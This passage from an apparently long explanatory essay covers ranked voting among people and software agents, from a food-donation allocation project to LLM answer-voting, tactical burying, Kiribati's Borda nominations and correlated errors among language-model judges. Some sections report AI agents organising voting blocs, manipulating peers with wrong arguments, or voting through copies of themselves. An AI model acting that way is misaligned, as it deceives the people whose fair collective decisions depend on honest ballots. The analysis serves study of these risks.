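The second policy now wins, and agent 1 gets nothing. After the split, a random policy gives agent 1's favourite a probability of one half on average, so a policy that gives it one third is better for agent 1 than only 26 percent of all policies, down from 56 percent. Giving the favourite a small probability adds so few points to agent 1's score that the total is highest when the favourite is left out. The max-quantile rule, which maximises the lowest score, instead raises the favourite's probability from 33 to about 53 percent to make up for agent 1's lower scores.

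If the two actions are exactly alike for every agent, merging them before measuring the volume restores the original result under both rules. If one delivers a parcel a minute later than the other, the designer has to decide whether they are one action or two, and the agents' preferences don't determine how much volume each should get.

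## Systems in which software agents vote by rank

A Borda count needs a ranking of the options from every agent. People may be willing to supply one for an occasional election, but not for a decision that comes up a hundred times a day. One solution, called virtual democracy, is to build a model of each person's preferences and use the models to rank the options.

### Voting on food donations

The most complete example comes from 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and canteens with surplus food contact the charity, and one of its dispatchers chooses an organisation to receive the food, such as a shelter or a food pantry. A volunteer then drives it there. On a busy day, each dispatcher handled over a hundred donations and often chose whichever recipient was convenient. As a result, a fifth of the recipient organisations got 70 percent of the donations. Sending more food to needier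 places might have meant longer drives for the volunteers.

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year-long project in which 23 participants designed an algorithm to recommend which organisations should receive a charity's food donations. The participants were three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six people from donor organisations. The people who ate the food had no vote, partly because the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests.

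Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions, each describing two imaginary recipients and asking which should get a donation. The descriptions covered eight factors, including the driving time, the clients' poverty rate and the number of weeks since the recipient's last donation. From the answers, the researchers estimated how much weight the participant gave each factor. A recipient's utility u is the weighted sum of its factors, and the model assumes that the participant prefers x to y with probability

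Φ(u(x) − u(y)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is close to the Bradley–Terry model, with a normal curve in place of the logistic one.

Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules by assigning points to the factors. They then saw both models and chose one to vote for them. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule. Fourteen of the participants then answered 50 new test questions. On average, the learned models predicted 83 percent of their answers and the written rules predicted 78 percent. One participant kept his written rule even though it predicted 76 percent of his answers and the learned model predicted 90 percent. He thought a policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case choices.

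For each donation, every model ranked all the available recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings. The models had already given each recipient a number, but adding up those numbers would have mixed scales that weren't comparable. Participants who wrote their own rules could use any range of points. The learned models were fitted on the assumption that everyone's choices are equally random, so a person who answers consistently gets larger utilities than one who wavers. Adding the utilities would have given consistent people more influence, whether or not they cared more about the outcome.

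### Unequal votes and what participants thought

All but one of the participants who discussed voting power thought a group's weight should depend on its role. On average, they proposed giving 46 percent of the votes to the staff, 24 percent to recipients, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. Even the donors gave their own group the lowest weight, or tied it for lowest, because they play no part once the food leaves their premises. The researchers divided each group's votes equally among its members, so one employee had 15.3 votes out of 100 and one donor had 1.8. This is a weighted Borda count in which the participants chose the weights.

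Five participants liked that the method gave every recipient a score, and four saw it as democratic. Three found it hard to think of an alternative, so their approval doesn't show that they preferred the Borda count to other voting rules. Participants trusted the result more because several groups had contributed. One volunteer called it fairer than "somebody sitting at a desk trying to figure it out on their own".

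Another volunteer lost some trust in the charity when she saw that the staff's models gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, which mattered most to her. She still thought the algorithm was fair, but couldn't tell whether other people had put as much effort into their models as she had.

The system showed dispatchers the twelve recipients with the highest totals and how each group ranked them on average. Often none of the twelve was any group's first choice, because broadly acceptable options tend to score highest under the Borda count. This effect is more noticeable when there are hundreds of options. Seven participants asked to see each group's favourite as well.

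The groups' disagreements were fairly mild. Every group's average model had distance among its three most important factors and favoured needier recipients. People differed mainly over how to balance the factors and whether larger or smaller organisations should have priority. Lee and colleagues say they still need to test the approach on polarised groups, which may have to deliberate as well as vote.

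### Effects on the donations

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations that the charity had already allocated over five months in 2018, with 380 eligible recipients.

| | Dispatchers' choices | Weighted Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations per recipient (0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median number of donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Share going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
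| Median poverty rate where donations went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly, sent more of it to poor areas and shortened the typical trip. Improving all three at once is more impressive than spreading donations evenly, which is easy if nothing else matters. Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32.

However, the Borda count may have contributed little to the improvement. The models accounted for how recently and how often each recipient had received food, so almost any way of combining them would probably have spread the donations. The researchers didn't test another voting rule on the same models. The simulation also included only some of the practical limits on dispatchers, such as opening hours and the types of food a recipient could handle.

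The Gini index here measures inequality between recipients, which are the options in this vote. It doesn't measure how satisfied the 23 voters or their four groups were with the result. Lee and colleagues planned to measure the groups' satisfaction once the system was in use.

It is unclear whether the charity's dispatchers ever used the system for live donations. The researchers built the interface into the charity's existing software but described field deployment as their next step. *Social Choice and AI* (Procaccia, 2026), a lecture by one of the system's designers, still reports only the results on past donations. There seems to be no published account of live use, or of the charity deciding against it.

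The charity has since adopted other AI tools, including one that sorts volunteers' feedback. In an article in *People Over Algorithms*, published by the charity's technology platform, Food Rescue Hero, Ridge argues for keeping people at the centre of decisions about food. The voting system was compatible with this view because it made recommendations and a dispatcher made the decisions.

### Why prediction errors matter

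The models sometimes mispredict a person's preferences, so a vote on the predicted rankings might have a different result from a vote on the true ones. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) asked which voting rules are least likely to be affected, and found that the Borda count is robust to these errors. This was the main reason for using it in the food project.

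They assume that each person has a true ranking and that the computer predicts a noisy version of it. The probability of a particular prediction is

φ^d / Z,

where d is the number of pairs that the prediction puts in the wrong order, φ is a number between 0 and 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Mallows model. When φ is close to 0 the prediction is nearly always right, and when φ is 1 every ranking is equally likely. Statisticians normally use the model for voters who all make errors about one shared true ranking. Here every voter has a different true ranking and the errors come from the computer, so the model is compatible with real conflicts of preference.

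With φ = 1/2 and three options, the computer orders neighbouring options correctly two thirds of the time and ranks a person's first choice above their last 76 percent of the time. The table shows the effect in a large population where, as in the group of five, 60 percent rank A, B, C and 40 percent rank B, C, A.

| | True rankings | Predicted rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Share preferring A to B | 60% | 49.5% |
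| Share preferring A to C | 60% | 59.0% |
| Share preferring B to C | 100% | 66.7% |
| Average rank score of A | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Average rank score of B | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Average rank score of C | 0.20 | 0.37 |

A is the true Condorcet winner, but B is the winner in the computer's predictions. The people who prefer A to B rank them next to each other, so the computer often swaps them by mistake. The people who prefer B to A rank C between them, so it makes the opposite mistake less often. More voters won't correct this, because the errors favour B on average.

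Kahng and colleagues use rankings of this form to prove that, for any level of noise, there are large populations where majority-based rules very probably rank some options differently on the predicted rankings than on the true ones. These populations have a clear majority on every pair of options, and the majorities form no cycles. The result applies to Copeland's rule, Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method.

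The Borda count ranks the options B, A, C in both columns. With three options, errors of this kind move every average towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the order stays correct if the population is large enough. Equal steps between ranks matter here, because with harmonic scores, rescaled to 1, 1/4 and 0, A leads B by 0.60 to 0.55 on the true rankings but trails by 0.47 to 0.49 on the predictions.

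This kind of robustness only means that a rule gives the same result with and without errors. Someone who thinks A should win because a majority prefers it will not be reassured to learn that the Borda count reliably picks B.

### How much error the Borda count can tolerate

When there are more than three options, errors shrink the steps near the ends of a ranking more than those in the middle, so a narrow lead can be reversed. The theorem therefore needs a minimum gap between two options. Let β be the probability, above 1/2, that the computer correctly orders a person's first choice and κ-th choice. For any ε above 0, there is a constant T such that if two options' average positions differ by at least

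2Tκ log κ

places, the predicted Borda count puts them in the true order with probability at least 1 − εⁿ, where n is the number of voters. The chance of a mistake therefore falls exponentially as voters are added.

The guarantee is weak for a group as small as the one in the food project. Kahng and colleagues put β at about 0.9 there. If κ is 30 and 23 voters have equal weight, the inequality behind the theorem gives a guarantee only when two recipients' average positions are at least about 155 places apart, out of 380. The recipients at the top of the list are likely to be much closer than that.

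The Borda count did far better than this in simulations with 100 voters and 40 options. There were no mistakes when φ was 0.3 or below, and at 0.4 the computer reversed fewer than 1 percent of pairs, even when their scores were close. Mistakes were much more common at φ = 0.9, when the computer orders neighbouring options correctly only 53 percent of the time, but they quickly became rarer as the gap between two options grew.

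Errors are more serious in the food project than the theorem assumes, for two reasons. First, the votes are unequal. With 46 percent of the weight on three people, independent errors average out only about as well as they would among twelve equal voters. Second, the errors are probably not independent, because all the models use the same few factors. A dispatcher may know that a certain shelter makes peach pies and would love a delivery of peaches, but none of the models can take this into account, and adding more voters of the same kind would not correct the omission.

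Kahng and colleagues expect a similar theorem to hold for other scoring rules that give fewer points for each lower place. They say they focused on the Borda count because it is practical and easy to explain. Majority-based rules such as Copeland's can also do well. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) simulated elections with 10 candidates and 100 voters whose rankings varied around one shared order. Copeland's rule and the Borda count gave the most robust results and plurality the least. Copeland's rule does badly in populations like the one in the table, where a small majority ranks two options next to each other and the minority ranks them far apart.

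### Language models that vote on answers

Developers often give several language-model agents the same problem and combine their answers. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found that most such systems use a majority vote, a judge or discussion until all agents agree. Ranked voting is less common. In 2024, Zhao and co-authors introduced GEDI, a module that lets agents vote by the Borda count and other ranked methods, and later experiments have used its voting rules for comparison.

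*When Agents Disagree* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) compared these rules on about 2,000 synthetic medical cases with 49 possible diseases. Each group had five agents running on the same language model with different instructions, so that, for instance, one leaned towards common diseases and another towards rare ones. Every agent named its five most likely diagnoses and gave each a probability. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the group's first choice was correct.

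| Language model | One agent at random | Plurality | Borda count | Ranked Pairs | Sum of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 70.1 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 71.7 | 72.7 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 69.2 | 71.4 | 72.5 | 72.3 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.4 | 54.1 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 57.9 |
| GLM-4-32B | 62.2 | 65.3 | 64.3 | 65.6 | 65.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.4 | 76.8 | 77.6 | 77.1 | 77.8 |
| Average | 65.0 | 67.8 | 68.0 | 68.2 | 69.3 |

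The Borda count beat plurality on three models and lost on two, and their averages are almost the same. Adding up the probabilities beat the Borda count on all five models, probably because rankings omit how confident each agent is. An agent that gives one disease 90 percent and another 5 percent produces the same ranking as an agent that gives them 48 and 47 percent, although the first agent's probabilities are much more informative if they are well calibrated. The way the count handles the 44 diseases that an agent leaves out may also affect the Borda totals.

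Chen and colleagues added a different kind of evidence, the language model's estimate of how likely each disease was to produce the patient's symptoms. Combining this with the agents' probabilities raised the average accuracy to 70.7 percent. The gain over summing the agents' probabilities alone was larger than any difference between the averages for plurality, Borda and Ranked Pairs, perhaps because agents running on the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

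*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also averages agents' probabilities instead of their ranks, to distinguish an agent that is 60 percent sure from one that is 99 percent sure. The three agents run on different language models and debate each question first. On 24 percent of the questions where they initially disagreed, they all ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. The system therefore passes a question to a person if the averaged probabilities leave more than one answer plausible. This caught 82 percent of the cases where the agents had agreed on a wrong answer.

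These experiments pool guesses about a correct answer instead of reconciling preferences, so the accuracies don't show which rule treats conflicting agents fairly. The advantage of adding probabilities doesn't extend to adding utilities, because probabilities have a common scale and utilities usually don't.

Robot swarms mostly use ranked voting to agree on an order of sites despite unreliable sensors. Each robot ranks several sites from its own sensor readings and exchanges rankings with its neighbours. The robots all want the best site, and their rankings differ only because their measurements differ.

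### Simulated stakeholders

*Lark* (Tanugula, Chintapalli and Chandra, 2025) describes a language-model system that comes closer to a real conflict of preferences. The system writes several strategies for a problem that affects different groups, such as where to build infrastructure. A language model then plays the role of each group and ranks the strategies. The system combines the rankings with a Borda count weighted by each group's influence, and deducts points from strategies that are too long. It copies the strategies that do best, adapts the copies to particular groups and repeats the process for five generations.

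Tanugula and colleagues tested Lark on 30 invented scenarios. Language-model judges gave its strategies a mean score of 29.4 out of 50. When simple averaging replaced the Borda count, the mean score fell to 27.0 (95 percent confidence interval for the difference, 1.7 to 3.1 points). For medical diagnoses, by contrast, averaging did better than the Borda count.

The judges scored completeness, feasibility, detail, respect for constraints and clarity. Only completeness had much to do with the stakeholders, since it included whether a strategy addressed all their main concerns. A strategy could score well on completeness and still give most of the benefit to one group. A better test of fairness would use real people's preferences to measure how good the chosen strategy was for each group.

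Lark's influence weights, like the weights in the food project, raise the question of who decides how much each group counts. Participants in the food project proposed the weights and could see how each group had ranked the results. Lark's stakeholders are simulated and cannot object to their weights, so the designer decides. Lark also copies successful strategies, which may affect the vote because near-copies can change which of the other options has the highest Borda total.

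## Agents that misreport their rankings or multiply their votes

In the examples so far, every agent reports its true ranking and votes once. Under the Borda count, an agent can often get a better result by lying about its ranking or by voting through copies of itself.

### Burying a rival

In the group of five, suppose the two agents who like B best really rank the options B, A, C, while the other three rank them A, B, C as before. With honest ballots, A wins with 4 points to B's 3.5, and C gets none. If the two agents instead report B, C, A, as in the earlier example, B wins by 3.5 to 3. Both agents prefer A to C, but they put A last because it is B's rival, a tactic voting theorists call burying.

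The main defence of the result in the group of five is that B is a good compromise because two agents rank A last. Burying weakens this defence because the ballots look the same whether those two agents find A intolerable or only slightly worse than B.

The tactic works well because of how the Borda count spaces its points. An honest agent that ranks B first and A second puts B ahead of A by 1/(m − 1), where m is the number of options. Moving A to the bottom raises this gap to a full point. Burying therefore doubles the agent's effect on the contest between A and B when there are three options, and multiplies it by ten when there are eleven. If the group of five had eleven options and everyone's top two were still A and B, A's honest lead would be only 0.1, and one of B's supporters could overturn it alone by burying A. Under plurality, burying achieves nothing because only first places count.

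A's three supporters can retaliate by all reporting A, C, B. If the other two agents still report B, C, A, then A wins with 3 points and C comes second with 2.5, even though every agent really ranks C last.

In a more evenly divided group, retaliation can elect the option that nearly everyone likes least. Suppose 49 of a hundred agents really rank A, B, C and another 49 rank B, A, C, while one ranks C, A, B and one ranks C, B, A. With 2, 1 and 0 points for the three places, honest ballots give A and B 148 points each and C only 4. If all 98 supporters of A and B bury their rival, the ballots are:

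| Reported ranking | Agents | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 49 | 98 | 0 | 49 |
| B, C, A | 49 | 0 | 98 | 49 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 99 | 99 | 102 |

C wins, and 98 agents get their last choice. This happens only if almost all of A's and B's supporters bury the rival option, since all three options would tie if one agent on each side stayed honest. But each agent has a reason to bury, because A and B start level and a single buried ballot breaks the tie. Once everyone is burying, each side would rather the other returned to honest rankings first. If one of A's supporters does so, C still wins with 101 points, and if two do, B wins.

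### No ranked rule is immune

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that any rule that picks one winner from the agents' rankings without using chance either has a dictator, whose favourite always wins, or sometimes gives an agent a reason to misreport its ranking. The theorem applies whenever at least three different options can win.

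With two options, majority voting gives agents no reason to lie. The same is true of some rules that use chance, such as random dictatorship, which adopts the first choice of a randomly chosen agent. But this rule can never choose a compromise that is nobody's first choice.

Tanugula and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe the weighted Borda count in Lark, their system of simulated stakeholders, as "robust to strategic manipulation". The theorem applies whenever there are at least three strategies to choose from and no stakeholder has enough weight to be a dictator. The weights also make burying more useful to influential stakeholders, since a group with three times the weight takes three times as many points from the rival it buries. Lark's stakeholders may well rank honestly, because a language model fills in their rankings and gains nothing from the result. This protection would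 disappear if real groups supplied their own rankings or wrote the descriptions from which the model infers their preferences.

### How easily agents can find a profitable lie

The theorem shows only that opportunities to manipulate exist. A rule might still be safe in practice if they were rare or hard to find.

An agent that knows all the other ballots can easily find its best lie under the Borda count. It puts its favourite first and ranks the rest in reverse order of their current totals, so that the strongest rival gets nothing. Two agents have a harder task because they have to coordinate their ballots. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2011), in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation*, give an example in which two honest agents rank C, A, B, D and B, C, A, D. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places, A has 3 points, B has 4, C has 5 and D has none. Two other agents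 want D to win. If they use the single-agent method one after the other, D gets 6 points but a rival gets 7. If they instead report D, B, A, C and D, A, C, B, all four options get 6 points, and D wins if the tie-break favours it.

Davies and colleagues proved that working out whether two such agents can succeed is NP-hard, which settled one of the last open questions of this kind about common voting rules. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and computational difficulty gives the Borda count little protection. They tested a quick method that fits the largest available scores into the gaps between D's total and its rivals'. In 99 percent of about 32,500 random elections with 4 to 128 options, it found the smallest coalition that could succeed, and it did at least as well when the voters' rankings resembled each other. Even the simpler method of adding one ballot at a time never needs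 more than one agent beyond the minimum.

These results assume that the manipulators know how everyone else will vote. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, instead gave manipulators information closer to an opinion poll. They trained over 100,000 small neural networks to vote tactically in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received one voter's utilities and a summary of the electorate's preferences, and output a ranking to submit. Its score was the voter's average gain in utility over voting honestly, divided by the difference in utility between that voter's best and worst candidates.

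The Borda count was among the easiest of the eight rules to exploit. The networks could exploit it knowing only the winner of each pairwise contest, though knowing more about the margins helped. First-place totals were much less useful, and with six candidates they barely helped a network exploit any rule except plurality. This makes sense because a voter who wants to bury a rival has to know who the main rival is, and first-place totals can be a poor guide to Borda totals.

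Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places, resisted manipulation by the networks well, although a voter with full information could exploit it. Minimax and Split Cycle, which always elect a Condorcet winner, were the most resistant rules overall. When the simulation placed voters and candidates at points on a plane, the networks couldn't learn to profit under either rule. They also failed against the Nanson rule. Using Borda totals to eliminate candidates in stages, rather than to pick the winner directly, can therefore remove much of the incentive to lie, at least for a lone manipulator among honest voters. Holliday and colleagues leave open what happens when everyone votes tactically, as in the example with a hundred agents.

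*Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) estimates how often a single voter or a group could, by voting differently, get a result that every member of the group preferred. Instant runoff was the least vulnerable of eight rules. The Borda count was among the most vulnerable, along with approval voting and range voting, in which voters give each candidate a numerical score. Asking agents how strongly they prefer each option, instead of asking for a ranking, therefore doesn't solve the problem, because they can exaggerate.

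Borda reportedly answered the criticism by saying his method was "intended for only honest men". Saari claimed that the Borda count minimises the likelihood of a small group manipulating the result. The simulations give little support to this claim, though the networks' scores measured how much a voter gains from manipulation, not how often the opportunity arises.

### Elections in Kiribati and Nauru

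The clearest real case comes from Kiribati, a Pacific island state whose parliament used the Borda count until 2002 to nominate candidates for president. *Social Choice in the South Seas* (Reilly 2002) describes the 1991 nominations, when eight politicians competed for four places on the national ballot. Each of the 41 members ranked four of the eight, giving them 4, 3, 2 and 1 points.

The governing party and a group of independents made a pact. Each side put its own leader first, gave second and third places mostly to two minor candidates from the alliance, and usually put the other side's leader fourth. The table shows the top five.

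| Candidate | First places | Second places | Third places | Fourth places | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teannaki (government) | 16 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 78 |
| Teiwaki (independents) | 12 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 69 |
| Boanareke (government) | 0 | 14 | 13 | 0 | 68 |
| Tinga (independents) | 0 | 11 | 13 | 4 | 63 |
| Tito (opposition) | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 53 |

Tito, the popular leader of the opposition, missed the ballot, while Boanareke and Tinga, whom no member ranked first, got on it. Those two went home to their islands and did not campaign. Together they received less than 10 percent of the national vote, and Teannaki became president. Nobody knows the members' honest rankings, but it is hard to believe that most of the alliance thought Boanareke and Tinga would make better presidents than Tito.

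A group with 28 of the 41 votes would have been powerful under any rule. But if each member had cast a single vote, Tito's ten votes would have guaranteed him a nomination, because the other 31 members couldn't have given four rivals ten votes each. The Borda count let the alliance use the same ballots to support its leaders and lift its minor candidates above Tito.

Reilly found no evidence of tactical voting in Nauru's parliamentary elections, but hardly any evidence against it either. Nauru's harmonic scores make burying less effective than equally spaced scores would, because an agent's second choice gets only half a point to begin with. Reilly argues that tactical voting is a serious danger in committees but a remote one in mass elections, where thousands of voters would need to know the likely result and coordinate their ballots.

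Software agents can easily exchange messages and calculate rankings, so a large group of them may behave more like a committee. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes a leader election in which researchers told language-model agents which model family they belonged to. It reproduces messages in which agents canvass for votes, appeal to their families as blocs and ask a rival candidate to stop splitting the vote. These messages show that some language models will organise a voting bloc without anyone explaining how, but they are too few to show how common the behaviour is. The election was also an ordinary vote for one leader rather than a count of rank scores.

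### Preferences inferred from behaviour

A system can infer agents' rankings from what they do instead of asking for them, as the policy method of Alamdari and colleagues allows. An agent that wants to bury A then has to act as if A were its worst option, which can lead it to a worse result.

This forces agents to sacrifice a lot to keep up some lies, but burying may not be one of them. The two agents who rank B, A, C need to hide only that they prefer A to C. If they can usually get B when acting for themselves, they rarely have to choose between A and C, so they can pretend to prefer C while giving up almost nothing. The pretence is also worthwhile if the group's decision matters more to them than the choices under observation. If an agent is a program, its owner may be able to run it with false goals during the observation period and change them afterwards.

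Virtual democracy, which votes with models of people's preferences, has a different safeguard. In the food donation project, nothing stopped participants from lying when they answered questions about imaginary recipients. But each participant had to settle on one model for every future donation, without knowing which recipients would be competing. A volunteer could exaggerate the importance of short drives, but couldn't lower the rank of whichever shelter was their favourite's main rival that day. Fixing the rankings before anyone knows the options is probably a better defence than inferring them from behaviour, and a system can do both.

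### Voting through copies

An agent that can create other agents can change the result without lying about its preferences. When everyone in the group of five reports honestly, A leads B by 4 points to 3.5. If one of B's supporters adds two copies of itself, and both rank B first, A second and C third, B gains 2 points and A gains 1, so B wins by 5.5 to 5.

Copying is more effective when combined with burying. One honest copy ties A and B at 4.5 points each, but one copy that reports B, C, A makes B win by 4.5 to 4. The difference grows with the number of options. With eleven options, an honest copy that ranks A just below B gives B 0.1 points more than A, while a copy that buries A gives B a full point more.

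Copied voters are a more general threat than duplicated options, whose effect depends on the rule. Any rule that counts each ballot equally and responds to the totals gives more power to an agent with more ballots. Majority rule fails too, since the two honest copies turn a minority of two out of five into a majority of four out of seven.

A voting rule is false-name-proof if no agent ever gains by casting more than one vote. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, report that when extra votes are free, all such rules are unresponsive to agents' preferences. Among those that also treat all options alike and never make an agent regret voting, the most responsive rule draws two options at random. If every ballot prefers the same one of the two, that option wins. Otherwise, a fair coin decides between them.

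In the honest group of five, this rule gives A and B a probability of 1/2 each. It would do the same if A had ninety-nine supporters and B had one, because a single dissenting ballot is enough to make the rule toss a coin. With the earlier ballots, where two agents rank B, C, A, the rule picks A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/6, even though every agent ranks C below B.

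Wagman and Conitzer consider the case where each extra vote takes some effort, such as opening another account. Suppose there are two options, and each agent gains 1 from getting its favourite and loses 0.01 for each extra vote it casts. A simple rule gives each option a probability of one half, then moves 0.01 of probability to the leader for each vote in its margin, until the leader is certain to win. An extra vote then never gains an agent more than the 0.01 it loses. A margin of one vote gives the majority's choice only a 51 percent chance, but a margin of fifty makes it certain. Large groups can therefore follow the majority fairly reliably, while in the group of five the choice remains close to a coin toss.

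### Living with some fake votes

Another approach is to assume that some votes are fake, but only up to a limit. People in computer security call one participant posing as many a Sybil attack, and voting rules designed to withstand it are called Sybil-resilient. These rules usually withstand it by favouring the status quo.

Under the Borda count, one ballot can change the gap between two options by at most 1 point, so f fake ballots can change it by at most f. The group therefore adopts a new option only if it leads the status quo by more than f points, which ensures that it also leads among the genuine voters.

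The drawback is that fake votes can block changes that most genuine voters want. With two options and up to a fifth of the votes fake, a change needs more than 60 percent of all votes. If every fake vote opposes it, more than 75 percent of the genuine voters have to support it. Once a third of the votes are fake, the genuine voters cannot pass anything, even if they all agree. In the honest group of five, A leads B by only half a point, so if B were the status quo, the possibility of one fake vote would be enough to keep B in place.

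The most direct remedy is to give votes to owners instead of agents. A person or company with three agents could divide one vote among them, so copying an agent would add no voting weight. This is a weighted Borda count, and it still responds to preferences as the ordinary rule does. But someone has to verify who owns each agent, which may be expensive or intrusive, and owners can still register agents under other people's names.

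An agent that reads everyone's arguments and uses its own judgment, instead of adding up rank scores, can also be manipulated. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, had a language-model agent answer questions after reading the opinions of five other agents, some of them instructed to argue for a wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two such agents, but their accuracy fell sharply with three. When all five argued for the wrong answer, one model was right less than 10 percent of the time. The questions had correct answers that the agent could often find alone, which gave it more protection than it would have in a dispute about preferences.

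### Many agents built on one model

Votes can also duplicate each other by accident. If many agents run on the same language model, or on models with similar training, the total may count one opinion many times.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven companies. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences from each of three data sets. In two of them, MNLI and SNLI, they had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, they had to choose the better of two explanations. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of a hundred human annotators. If k voters' errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effective votes is

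k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The effective number of votes from k models equals k when their errors are independent and 1 when their errors are identical. On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more similar models could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar test of fifteen models on legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

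| Test | Models voting | Majority vote correct | Best single model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because one can't always tell in advance which model will be best. On MNLI the majority still beat the average model by about 4.5 percentage points. But nine independent voters of the same quality would have been right about 94 percent of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but that doesn't make the votes more independent.

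*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found an even higher correlation, 0.96, when Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made predictions about stocks. Together the three were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters, and their majority was right 59.9 percent of the time instead of the 64.9 percent expected from three independent voters. Using better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that more accurate ones tended to have more strongly correlated errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

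Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, suggest this happens because large models learn from overlapping data, so another model adds little new information. They recommend using a few agents whose information is as independent as possible. Changing the voting rule is unlikely to be enough. Kohli tried weighting the models by accuracy and by estimated patterns of error, but this closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent voters, even with the correct answers available to set the weights.

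These studies all measure errors on questions with a correct answer. When agents represent people's preferences, similar ballots are not necessarily a fault, because if a thousand people want the same thing, their agents should all vote for it, whatever model they run on. The danger is that the model fills in preferences its users never expressed.

Under the Borda count, such details can decide the result. Suppose B's two supporters in the group of five tell their agents only that they want B. If the model ranks A second by default, A wins by 4 to 3.5. If it ranks C second by default, B wins by 3.5 to 3. The second default has the same effect as coordinated burying, although nobody has lied and neither user has expressed an opinion about A or C.

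Reducing the weight of agents that share a model would be a poor remedy, because people would lose voting power for choosing a popular product. It would be better for an agent to leave options tied when it doesn't know its user's view. If both agents put B first and A and C joint last, A and B tie at 3.5 points, and the group can see that the result depends on a question it hasn't yet asked.

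## Repeated decisions and agents that can leave

With only two options, the Borda count is the same as majority rule, so a fixed majority can win every time. If five agents make ten such decisions, and the same three always disagree with the same two, the two lose all ten by 3 points to 2.

### Voting on packages

The group could instead rank whole packages, each of which settles all ten decisions at once. Ten yes-or-no decisions make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 packages. This doesn't help the two agents if the blocs oppose each other equally on everything. Their ranking is then the exact reverse of the other three's, so a package that scores s with each of the three scores 1 − s with each of the two. The total is

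3s + 2(1 − s) = 2 + s,

which is highest when the three win everything.

Packages help when the blocs care most about different decisions. With two decisions, for example, the bloc of three might care more about the first and the bloc of two more about the second.

| Package | Score from each of the three | Score from each of the two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three win both | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| The three win the first, the two win the second | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3.33 |
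| The two win the first, the three win the second | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.67 |
| The two win both | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The group now makes a trade that separate votes would have missed. With two decisions, a minority gets the one it cares about if it has more than a third of the votes. Larger packages lower this threshold, so how well the Borda count protects a minority depends partly on how many decisions the group bundles together. Suppose there are ten decisions, and each bloc has five that matter so much to it that winning one more of them outweighs all of the other five. Giving each bloc its own five scores 4.85 points, compared with 3 for letting the majority win all ten, and would still win if the minority were only one agent in thirty. A bloc that wins its own five already ranks the package above at least 992 of the other 1,023, so winning the rest adds very little to its score.

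Separate votes can also leave everybody worse off. Suppose three agents vote on three projects, each worth 1 to two of them and −3 to the third, who is a different agent each time. Every project passes by two votes to one, and every agent ends up with 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. Benoît and Kornhauser (2010), in *Only a dictatorship is efficient*, show that electing an assembly seat by seat is efficient only under extreme conditions. A Borda count over packages of decisions never picks a package that every agent ranks below the same other package, and in this example it rejects all three projects. But the agents have to know the decisions in advance, and twenty yes-or-no decisions give them over a million packages to rank.

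### Gustafsson's objection

A series of decisions can go wrong in a similar way if the balance of votes shifts between them. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) uses this to object to every method for handling moral uncertainty that avoids comparing amounts of value between theories. These methods include the Borda rule, which MacAskill and colleagues defend for theories that only rank options.

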